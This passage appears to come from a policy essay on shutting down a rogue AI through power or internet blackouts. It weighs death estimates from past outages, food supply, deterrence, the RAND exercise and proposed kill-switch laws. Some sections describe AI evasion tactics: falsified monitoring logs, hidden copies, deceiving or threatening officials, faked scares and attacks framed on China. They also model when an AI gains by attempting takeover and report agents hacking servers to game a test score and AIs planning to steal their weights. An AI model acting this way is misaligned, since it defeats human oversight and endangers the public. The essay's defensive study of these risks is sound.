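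Of the four blackouts, only Puerto Rico's lasted for months. Hurricane Maria destroyed the electricity grid there in September 2017, and the government at first counted 64 deaths. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died. From the 38 deaths reported after the hurricane, they estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of the year, with a range of 793 to 8,498. The survey missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left in the household to report the death. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

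*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg et al., 2018) used death records instead and found 2,975 excess deaths by the following February. This figure adjusts for migration, because so many people left the island that fewer deaths would normally have been expected there. Without that adjustment, the estimate would have been only 1,191. Even the higher figure leaves out people who fled to the mainland and died there, according to the University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria*. Around 3,000 is probably the best estimate, but the true number could be well above that.

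### How the harm grows from hours to weeks

In the first hours, a power cut mainly endangers people who depend on a particular machine. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of New York households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, rising to nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods, which tend to be poorer. Lifts also stop. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that the 2003 blackout stopped the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings of more than six floors, so an old person on the tenth floor could be stuck without water.

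People also get hurt trying to cope without power. Generators and stoves give off carbon monoxide, which can kill a family in a closed room, and candles start fires. Accidents like these caused four of the eight deaths officials reported in Spain and Portugal. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* adds slower ambulances and closed pharmacies to the likely causes of death in New York.

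After a few days, people with chronic illnesses start to miss treatment. Kidney patients usually need dialysis three times a week, and a dialysis centre needs electricity and a lot of clean water. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* notes that Puerto Rico's centres appear to have run short of generator fuel, water and working phones after Hurricane Maria. A month after the storm, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again. Patients at home had nowhere cold to keep their medicines, according to *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*, and fuel shortages made every other problem worse.

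Over weeks, losing clean water becomes as serious as losing light and heat. Kishore and colleagues found that after Hurricane Maria the average household went 84 days without electricity and 68 without water before the end of the year. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared the six months after the storm with the same months a year earlier. The risk of dying from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rose by 43%, from suicide by 41%, from heart disease by 18% and from diabetes by 15%. Cancer deaths hardly changed, perhaps because missing a few months of treatment takes longer to cause death.

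The Puerto Rican figures don't show each extra week without power being worse than the one before. BuzzFeed's method gives 961 excess deaths for roughly the first 38 days, or 25 a day, while 2,975 deaths by the end of February is about 18 a day, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates treat migration differently. Kishore and colleagues also found no clear link between remoteness and death rates, although the most remote households waited longest for power. With only 38 deaths in their sample, they could easily have missed one. The daily toll most likely fell because help kept arriving, including generators and water filters that clinics shipped in from the mainland, and because people who couldn't cope moved out.

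### Cutting networks but leaving the power on

Governments shut down the internet often, so there are many examples to study. *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026), a report from the review site Top10VPN, counts 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries in one year. Most were much milder than drastic containment would be, since fewer than half of the 120,095 hours of disruption were complete blackouts and much of the rest were blocks on social media.

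The most useful example is Iran, which imposed an internet blackout during the war of 2026. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) reports that it lasted 88 days. *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level for much of that time. Top10VPN estimated that an earlier shutdown, in January, cost $37.4 million a day, according to the news site Context. An official of Iran's chamber of commerce, quoted in *۲۴ ساعت بدون اینترنت* (Iran Press News, 2026), put direct losses at $30–40 million a day, and the total at $80 million a day with indirect effects. At $37.4–80 million a day, 88 days would cost about $3.3–7 billion, a serious loss but far short of an economic collapse.

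Iran runs a domestic network that keeps many banks and government services working when its foreign links are down. Officials fighting a rogue AI might not have that advantage, because they couldn't safely leave such a network running if copies of the AI were already inside the country.

The cost estimates are also shaky. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open internet access, estimates that one day offline would cost Italy close to $5 million. That is about a seventh of the estimate for Iran, although Italy's economy is several times larger. It is also less than a thousandth of what Italy produces in a day, which is hard to believe for a country whose shops and hospitals rely on the internet. Iran Press News puts the cost for Egypt at $125.1 million a day, using a figure from a calculator made by the monitoring group NetBlocks. That figure is hypothetical rather than measured,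 because the calculator works from the size of the economy, the number of internet users and how much they depend on the internet.

Estimates like these leave out a lot. The OECD put the direct cost of Egypt's five-day internet shutdown in 2011 at $90 million, excluding tourism and investment. The Internet Society says the damage to investors' confidence is greater than the measured loss but impossible to quantify. None of these figures includes deaths, and all of them come from shutdowns during which the rest of the world stayed online and could keep supplying goods.

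Network cuts may also lead to power cuts. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister of communications, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if satellite internet spread widely, the government could no longer cut off internet access in a crisis and would have to switch off the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) calls this an unusually direct admission. Officials who relied on a network shutdown as the humane option could also have to cut the power if the AI had satellite terminals.

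### A range for one country

These studies allow a rough estimate of what various outages would do to a country of 50 million people, assuming its neighbours were unaffected.

| Outage | Evidence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One day without networks | Spain, as an upper limit | None to a few hundred |
| Ten hours without power, mild weather | Spain, 2025 | About 190 (30 to 330) |
| Over a day without power, hot weather | New York, 2003 | About 550 |
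| Several days of power cuts, severe cold | Texas, 2021 | About 1,200 (700 to 1,700) |
| A month without power | Puerto Rico, 2017 | 11,000 to 20,000 (3,000 to 37,000) |

The first row is a guess based on the second. Spain's blackout took down most communications along with the power, so losing networks alone should kill fewer people per hour than a blackout. One day offline would cost about $4 million at the Italian rate per person and perhaps $55 million at the Egyptian rate. The Texas figure is probably too low for a complete blackout, because many Texans kept their power.

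The lower estimate in the last row is BuzzFeed's 961 deaths in 38 days, scaled to 30 days and a larger population. The higher one scales Kishore and colleagues' 4,645 deaths in 102 days in the same way, and the range in brackets comes from the limits of their survey. Some of these people died because of wind and floods, which a deliberate blackout wouldn't cause. But some Puerto Ricans got their power back within the month.

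Even the worst of these figures is less than 0.1% of the population. Scaled up to 8.2 billion people, the estimates for a month without power come to between 2 and 3 million deaths, less than a hundredth of the 400 million in the earlier illustration. A month-long worldwide blackout that killed 3 million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would be much easier to justify than one that killed 400 million. Anyone who expects hundreds of millions of deaths therefore needs to explain why a worldwide blackout would kill so many more people per person affected than the one in Puerto Rico did.

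### The dispute over electromagnetic pulse

The most alarming figures come from the debate over high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). The United States Congress set up the EMP Commission in the early 2000s to study the danger. At a hearing in 2008, a congressman described a novel in which a pulse shuts down the country and 90% of Americans die within a year, and asked whether this was realistic. The commission's chairman, William Graham, said it was in the correct range, which would have meant about 270 million deaths in a population of about 300 million.

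Graham reasoned that about 30 million people could live in the country as a basically rural economy, so the other 90% could not. The figure therefore depends on the power staying off for a year, with few repairs in that time and little food from abroad. He didn't get it from studying blackouts, and he admitted that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of such a large country. At Puerto Rico's monthly rates, a year without power would kill less than half of one per cent of the population.

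In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded largely by electricity companies, reached a much less frightening conclusion. Its equipment tests and grid models showed that one nuclear explosion above the United States could black out several states at once, but would probably not cause a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. EPRI expected few of the largest transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, to burn out. Recovery would take about as long as after other big blackouts if companies had already protected their control electronics against the initial burst.

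EPRI and Graham disagree mainly about how long the power would stay off. EPRI's case on this is stronger because it rests on tests, while Graham's rests on a supposition. But EPRI's members would have to pay for extra protection, which gives them a reason to welcome a mild result. More importantly, EPRI studied a single explosion, whereas an attack on a rogue AI at close to full strength might need 50 to 100 of them over the United States. Later work hasn't settled the matter. Vermeer (2025) cites EPRI's work but still expects HEMP to do massive harm to electricity supplies, some of it possibly permanent.

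A deliberate shutdown would leave the transformers intact, so engineers could restart the grid once officials allowed it. But officials might keep the power off for months if they were still hunting for hidden copies of the AI. That could cause the long blackout Graham feared, even if EPRI is right about the equipment.

### Food after the machines stop

Starvation is the most likely way for a blackout to kill hundreds of millions of people. Modern farms need diesel, fertiliser and pesticides, and factories can't make these without power. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change if the world's industry stopped. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies, yields would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once these supplies ran out, yields would be 35–48% below normal.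 The worst-hit areas, which include parts of Europe and the Americas, could lose up to 75% of their yields. Most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial supplies.

Trade would suffer too. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn et al., 2025) applies losses of this kind to a network model of trade in the same four crops. Most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their imports. The real disruption could be worse, because the model includes only the effect of smaller harvests on trade, and not ports without electricity for their cranes or importers whose banks are offline.

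If 40% of the harvest were lost, fewer than 40% of people might starve, because roughly a third of the world's grain goes to farm animals and people could eat most of it. World grain stocks also usually equal about three or four months' consumption, though China holds a large part of them. A one-month blackout would probably do little damage to the harvest unless it came at planting or harvest time.

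Moving food would be the more urgent problem. A city shop holds a few days' supply and reorders by computer, and the lorries that restock it need fuel from electric pumps. Gruetzemacher thinks even a few days of sustained digital disruption could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains. If deliveries failed badly enough, people could starve even if silos held enough grain to feed them. If 5% of the world's people starved this way, about 410 million would die, which is close to the figure in the earlier illustration.

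### Why the whole world is not a bigger Puerto Rico

Multiplying Puerto Rico's death rate by the world's population assumes everyone would get as much outside help as Puerto Ricans did. That help was slow, but it included fuel, engineers, medical supplies and a place to go. Kishore and colleagues found that 41% of the people who left their homes because of the hurricane went to the mainland. Texas and Spain also had neighbours with working infrastructure, and their blackouts ended before most people ran out of food.

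In a worldwide blackout, nobody would have generators to spare. Repairs would also be much slower, because the factories that make replacement parts might have no power and the ports that receive them might be closed. Each shortage would prolong the others. Water companies can't run their pumps without fuel, and hospitals that lose their water supply can't treat the people who fall ill from drinking out of rivers. This process had begun in Puerto Rico when outside supplies interrupted it. The death rate in a worldwide blackout could start near Puerto Rico's and then climb steeply, though nobody knows when.

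Other errors would make the estimated death toll too high. More than 600 million people already live without electricity, and many others farm their own food. Governments facing a worldwide emergency might ration supplies strictly and order factories to make what people needed most. Officials also may not need to cut power everywhere at once. If half the world kept its electricity, it could send help to the other half, so blacking out regions in turn might kill far fewer people, provided that the AI couldn't move between them.

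A sensible estimate of the deaths from a month without power worldwide ranges from a few million to hundreds of millions. A few days would kill far fewer people, and a year could kill billions. Officials would also struggle to track the death toll. Spain's blackout interrupted the system that collects death records, which stayed disconnected for several days. In a longer blackout, officials might have to decide whether to continue the shutdown without knowing how many deaths it had already caused.

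### Preparing people to survive containment

Governments could avoid much of this harm by preparing for it. Gruetzemacher calls such preparation "resilience to containment". He would begin with food, because researchers have already worked out ways to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no country has acted on their work. He also lists medicines, electricity, and gas for heating in cold countries. He is sceptical about existing government plans because the public can't tell whether those plans would cope with a nationwide crisis.

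Some countries have useful reserves. Switzerland requires companies to keep several months' worth of staple foods, along with stocks of fuel and common medicines. A reserve is most useful if it is close to the people who will need it. A warehouse of rice 300 kilometres from a city is little help when the lorries have no diesel. A government might therefore do better to pay households and schools to store a few weeks' food than to build one large depot.

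Medical preparations could prevent many deaths, but not all. In Kishore and colleagues' survey, families blamed delayed or missed medical care for about a third of the deaths after the hurricane. If preparation had prevented all of those deaths, the estimate for a month without power in the country of 50 million would fall from 11,000–20,000 to roughly 7,000–13,000. Florida now requires nursing homes to have enough backup power to keep residents cool for four days. That would have been enough for the blackouts in New York and Spain, but it would not last through a month-long blackout.

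Solar panels and batteries can run a clinic's refrigerators or a village pump indefinitely, though most rooftop systems switch off when the grid fails unless the owner has bought extra equipment. But local power that runs a neighbourhood's computers could also run a hidden copy of the AI. Governments should therefore start with equipment that does one necessary job, such as a solar-powered pump or a ventilator with a built-in battery, and think carefully before giving every office building an independent supply.

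Satellite internet would keep people connected during a network shutdown, but the AI might be able to use it too. Voice radio is much safer because an AI can't copy itself through speech, although it could imitate an official's voice. People could pay with cash, which needs no network. Sweden, where few people still use cash, has been arranging for shops to accept cards offline for essential goods during disruptions of up to a week. Card terminals would still need power, so in a blackout people would need cash or ration coupons.

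### Deterrence and the temptation to act too soon

Gruetzemacher gives a second reason for preparing. Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill a vast number of people may never order one, even when it is the only way to stop the AI. They are more likely to act if they know that people have food, water and medicine. A hostile AI would then have to take the threat of a shutdown seriously, and might decide not to attempt a takeover.

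Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of taking over if officials leave the power on, and a 40% chance if they cut it. It values success at 1, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.5. If there is only a 20% chance that officials would dare to cut the power, the attempt is worth 0.56 to the AI, so it tries. If preparation raises that chance to 80%, the attempt is worth only 0.44, so the AI does better to cooperate and officials don't have to cut the power. Preparation would also help in negotiations, because people who have less to lose from a fight don't need to concede as much to avoid one.

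Deterrence would fail if a blackout made little difference to the AI's chances, or if the AI didn't believe the threat. It might also fail against an AI with nothing to lose. Gruetzemacher himself expects that a system that knows developers will soon replace it may take large risks. A patient AI might spoil the reserves first, or stay hidden until people stopped paying for them. The preparations would also save lives in storms and ordinary blackouts, so they are worth having even if they never deter an AI.

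A more troubling objection is that leaders might become too ready to act. Economists call this sort of problem *moral hazard*, where people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. Gruetzemacher's own rule sets a lower threshold for shutdowns that would do less damage. In the earlier example, a blackout that would kill 400 million people and cut the chance of extinction by 20 percentage points was justified only if the threat was at least 24% likely to be real. If preparation cut the deaths to 40 million, the threshold would fall to 2.4%. Officials who ordered a blackout every time the likelihood reached 2.4% would respond to about 40 false alarms for every real threat, and those unnecessary blackouts would kill some 1.6 billion people in total.

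Governments often shut down the internet, and doing so has few drawbacks for the people who order it, which suggests that this worry is realistic. The Internet Society counts 140 shutdowns in Iraq between 2018 and 2025, despite a lack of evidence that they work. Governments have imposed shutdowns during exams as well as coups, and Context quotes Top10VPN's finding that in 2025 they increasingly did so pre-emptively, citing security.

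The best reply is that a lower threshold isn't a mistake if blackouts really would do less harm. At 2.4%, those 40 false alarms would do as much harm as the one real success prevented, and at any higher probability the blackouts would save more people than they killed. Officials who estimated the harm correctly and counted everybody's deaths would do at least as well with preparation as without it, because they could keep using the old threshold. Refusing to store food to make leaders afraid to act would be cruel, since bystanders would die if the leaders acted anyway.

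But this reply depends on officials counting the harm properly, and they would have reasons not to. A government with full warehouses might black out a region that included poorer countries with none. In Puerto Rico, deaths rose by 43% in the least developed municipalities, so an average can hide large differences even within one small island. Officials might also trust reserves that existed mainly in official records. A planned one-day blackout of one district, with generators standing by for patients, would show whether the pumps started and the shops could take payments. Until the reserves have passed such tests, officials should assume that a shutdown would do as much harm as it would with no reserves.

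## Recognising the emergency and deciding who may act

Even in a well-prepared country, officials would have to know when to order a shutdown. The first signs of a hostile superintelligence might look like an ordinary cyberattack, a software fault or sabotage by another state. Officials who waited would probably find out more, but the AI would be spreading in the meantime, and within days a blackout might no longer stop it.

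### What waiting gains and costs

Officials can use the expected-harm test to judge when waiting is worth the risk. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the threat is real (q = 0.3). If it is, a blackout now would cut the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points (s = 0.4). As before, extinction would kill 8.2 billion people and the blackout 400 million. On average, acting now averts 984 million deaths and causes 400 million, so it saves a net 584 million lives.

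The officials could instead wait while investigators examine a captured copy of the AI. There is a 29% chance that the results raise q to 0.9, in which case they order the blackout. Otherwise q falls to 0.05 and they leave the power on. The value of waiting depends on how much s falls in the meantime:

| Choice | s when officials act | Net lives saved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.4 | 584 million |
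| Wait, and the AI spreads slowly | 0.35 | 642 million |
| Wait, and the AI spreads quickly | 0.1 | 99 million |

Waiting is better only if s stays above about 0.32. If the blackout loses a fifth of its effect during the delay, the officials would have done better to act at once.

Waiting reduces the officials' chance of killing 400 million people over a false alarm from 70%, if they act immediately, to about 3%. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die should therefore be more willing to wait. If each death the officials cause counts twice as much as each one they fail to prevent, waiting is better when s is above about 0.19.

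The example assumes a very good investigation that would detect about 88% of real threats and wrongly flag only 4% of harmless ones. A hostile AI would try to spoil the investigation. If it hid so well that investigators detected only half of real threats, a reassuring result would still leave q at about 18%. With s at 0.35, that is high enough to justify the blackout. The officials should then order the blackout whatever the investigators found, so waiting for the result would not have changed the decision.

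Officials may be able to slow the AI down while they investigate by isolating suspicious data centres and restricting networks. If this kept s at 0.35 instead of letting it fall to 0.1, the value of waiting would rise from 99 million lives to 642 million. Even if these restrictions killed a few million people, they would be better than an immediate blackout. But they might alert the AI, and officials couldn't be sure how well they were working.

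### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, published in October 2025, gives some idea of how officials might behave before they know what they are facing. RAND ran it four times with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group played the American president's senior security advisers for two hours.

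In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. The organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

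The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A mistaken accusation could therefore start a war and lose the United States the help of the government it most needed. A hostile AI that understood this would have good reason to make its attacks seem to come from China.

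The players also became less patient when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, and leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Real officials might likewise act before the end of an investigation that was worth waiting for. The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These would also be sensible ways to slow an AI down while investigators worked.

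In every group, players doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. They wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first and how that would affect the economy. Once they knew about the AI, their ideas for attacking it ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

The organisers told the players that the AI had gone rogue, so the exercise did not test whether anyone could recognise this. They also wrote the scenario to emphasise loss of control. The exercise is better evidence about how much harm a wrong judgement could do than about how often officials would make one.

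### The intrusion of July 2026

The closest real case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the agents used an unreleased OpenAI model and were taking part in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. In August METR, an independent evaluator, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

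OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its own agent was responsible for the incident, which avoided months of uncertainty about whether a foreign government was behind it. Attribution was easy in this case because the developer still existed, had records of the test and was willing to admit what had happened. A superintelligence that had falsified its developer's records would be much harder to identify.

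The motive took longer to establish. To the people defending Hugging Face's servers, agents chasing a test score might have looked much like agents gathering resources for a takeover. If governments had responded with drastic containment, they would have made a terrible mistake over a false alarm. Dismissing the incident because the motive was fairly harmless would also be a mistake, since agents with worse aims might use the same methods.

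OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an AI monitor that watches the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Autonomous shutdown is reasonable when a mistake would interrupt one company's service for a few hours, but not when it would cut off a country's electricity.

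### False alarms and missed warnings

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Ground radar would soon have detected any real missiles. Officials looking for a rogue AI might have no independent check like the radar and would have less idea than Petrov of what a real attack should look like.

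Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose officials apply the investigation from the worked example to every serious cyberattack, and only 1% of these attacks come from a hostile superintelligence. Only about 18% of the attacks that investigators flag would then be real threats, so more than four-fifths of the blackouts ordered on this evidence would be mistakes. Officials would need other reasons for suspicion before relying on such a test.

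The opposite mistake may be more common at AI companies. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that companies have repeatedly seen AIs planning to steal their own weights and have explained each case away by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. Those explanations may well have been correct, but a company that always has one ready could also dismiss a real danger.

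Companies also have money to lose. In Hall's article, Vermeer says they have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where one would be trivial to build, because shutting a system down is costly and helps competitors. The computer scientist Mark Nitzberg adds that people may have to decide without all the information. A developer might therefore fail to stop its own model while doing so would do little damage, and leave the government to consider a blackout later.

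### Why American officials could not quickly cut the power

Suppose officials recognise a rogue AI while it is still running in one known building. Colgan and colleagues argue that the American authorities still could not lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough. Their paper, which Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published in October 2026, sets out a ladder of six steps, each more costly and less precise than the one before:

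| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | Developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
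| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and internet exchanges | They miss a connection, or the legal power is unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the electricity grid | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

They see early signs of trouble on the first two steps. AI agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and some have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

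Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous AI, because they think people might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. In their main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. It sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't shut the AI down because it has no control over the adapted version or the hardware.

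If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI could have copied itself elsewhere.

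A lawful order might also achieve nothing. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways it could fail, including not knowing where the AI is running, uncertainty about which institution has the necessary authority, and backup power. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. Officials might therefore have to send people into the building as well as cut off its grid supply.

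Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable AI could cause several of these failures on purpose. It could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody realised one was needed. Officials shouldn't treat the six steps as six independent chances to stop it. If each step had an independent 50% chance of failing, all six would fail less than 2% of the time. The chance could be far higher against an AI working to defeat them all.

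The paper covers only American law, and it does not show that a president would leave the power on while humanity was dying. A president who believed this was happening would probably order a shutdown even without legal authority. But power company staff who had never practised one might lose hours checking whether they could legally obey. Ignoring the law would also mean ignoring any limits it set on how long the blackout could last.

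### Proposals for shutdown powers

The leading American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a serious incident had occurred. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach.

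Any one of the following would count as a serious incident:

- The AI unintentionally kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- It sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last condition is so broad that a minor malfunction might meet it, though the bill requires the order to be proportionate. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

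The bill is narrow in other ways. It covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would probably be too small. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and as Broadband Breakfast points out, the July breach began in a test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents left the testing environment, but an emergency would be a bad time for that argument. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if an escaped AI is most vulnerable in its first few hours.

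More importantly, the bill would let the Secretary order a company to stop running its own AI, but it would not authorise regional blackouts or an internet shutdown. It would help with the third step of the ladder but do little about copies on other people's computers. The bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu, who had just won a House Democratic leadership post, hoped to pass it before the year's session ended. Feldgoise and colleagues link to several similar proposals, including a Senate bill, another House bill and an executive order by California's governor.

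ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal to let a British minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort. The campaign group developed the proposal with the Labour MP Alex Sobel. According to Computer Weekly, the power was meant to cover AI-assisted attacks by states and others, cyberattacks by autonomous AI, and a superintelligence that might escape human oversight.

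The British government rejected a last-resort power in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). This is true of AI in general, but closing one data centre would not require a minister to turn off all AI.

In October the government proposed a law that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused, Smith reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). She complains that Parliament would have only about a day to examine it. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Inspections might help officials recognise a dangerous system earlier, but they would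 not give anyone the authority to stop it.

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in November, neither endorse nor oppose a particular bill. They want officials to establish where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, who controls the necessary equipment, how to reach them, and how to check that the shutdown worked before issuing an order. The person who can carry out a shutdown may not work for the developer, so an order sent to the wrong company could waste the time in which a shutdown would have been effective.

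Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both criticisms seem fair. A government could do much of the preparation now, by listing data centre operators and rehearsing a shutdown with them, without first settling how likely a superintelligence is.

### Whether the danger is too speculative

Some critics think governments should not create emergency powers for a danger that may never exist. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They consider catastrophic misalignment a very speculative risk. They also worry that drastic policies to prevent it would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

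Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), explains why they distrust these probabilities. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, as insurers count car crashes, and no theory of AI takeover comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves forecasters' personal judgements, which differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic government should not impose heavy burdens on people because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

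This is a serious objection to the worked example, because nobody would know whether q was 0.3 or 0.003. At 0.003, with s at 0.4, the blackout would avert about 10 million deaths on average and cause 400 million. Officials could justify either decision by choosing the expert whose estimate they preferred.

But the objection is stronger against ordering a blackout than against planning for one. Evidence from an actual escape could be much better than a forecast made years earlier, and the plans would cost little. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour safety measures such as monitoring and circuit breakers, which would be useful if AI stayed an ordinary technology. Even with no law on drastic shutdowns, a frightened government could still order one without having agreed on any standard of evidence.

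### Abuse and provocation

A government might use a shutdown power against an AI company that criticised it or refused to do military work. Governments already cut off the internet during exams and protests, which suggests that they would not reserve a shutdown power for superintelligences. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would both decide whether an incident had occurred and hear the first appeal, and orders would have no expiry date.

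Supporters can reply that a judge may be too slow. A time limit would deal with much of this conflict between speed and oversight. Officials could act immediately, but their order would lapse after perhaps three days unless a court or another independent body had seen the evidence and renewed it. This would work well for closing data centres but less well for a continental blackout, because many of the victims could die within the three days. A second authority should therefore have to approve a blackout beforehand.

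The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch could cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Hospitals and air traffic control might rely on an AI that officials, or a hacker who gained control of the switch, could turn off in seconds. The bill partly addresses the danger of a sudden loss of service by suggesting that operations that depend on the AI be moved to a backup system or an earlier version. Manual controls like those Gruetzemacher proposes for power stations would also be harder to hijack.

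An AI might not need to hijack the switch if it could trick officials into using it. A system far too weak to kill 400 million people itself might be able to fake signs of a superintelligence, and a government might then black out a continent. A terrorist group or hostile state could try the same thing. A hostile AI could also stage harmless scares until officials stopped responding to them.

Officials could guard against faked evidence by requiring evidence from several sources that one attacker would struggle to corrupt together. For example, engineers could remove suspicious computers from several sites, examine them on isolated equipment and report in person. But a real hostile AI would use that time to spread. It therefore makes most sense to require such evidence for the measures that would kill the most people. Officials could reasonably isolate a single data centre on weaker evidence,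 because doing so causes little harm.

### One government acting for everyone

A government has the clearest authority over data centres on its own territory, but closing them could still hurt people abroad who depend on them. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports one response to the British proposals, that the country's firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they wrote the rules, but American law defines this as infrastructure vital to the United States, so they would not have to consider the risk to a hospital in Kenya, for example.

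No government has clear authority to cut off another country's networks or power without that country's agreement. The case for doing it anyway is that an AI could kill everyone while diplomats negotiated, and that one government should not be able to doom the rest of the world by refusing. In 1666 the Lord Mayor of London was reluctant to pull down houses in the path of the Great Fire without their owners' consent, and the fire went on to destroy most of the old city. The comparison is limited because nobody in London doubted that the fire was real, whereas governments might doubt that an AI is a threat.

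If every government may act on its own judgement, the most easily alarmed one will decide for everybody. Bostrom and two colleagues have called this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose ten governments could each black out the world, and each has an independent 4% chance of mistaking a harmless scare for a real threat. The chance that at least one of them orders a blackout is about 34%. If a second government has to agree, the chance falls to about 6%. If each government has an 88% chance of recognising a real emergency, at least two would almost certainly recognise it.

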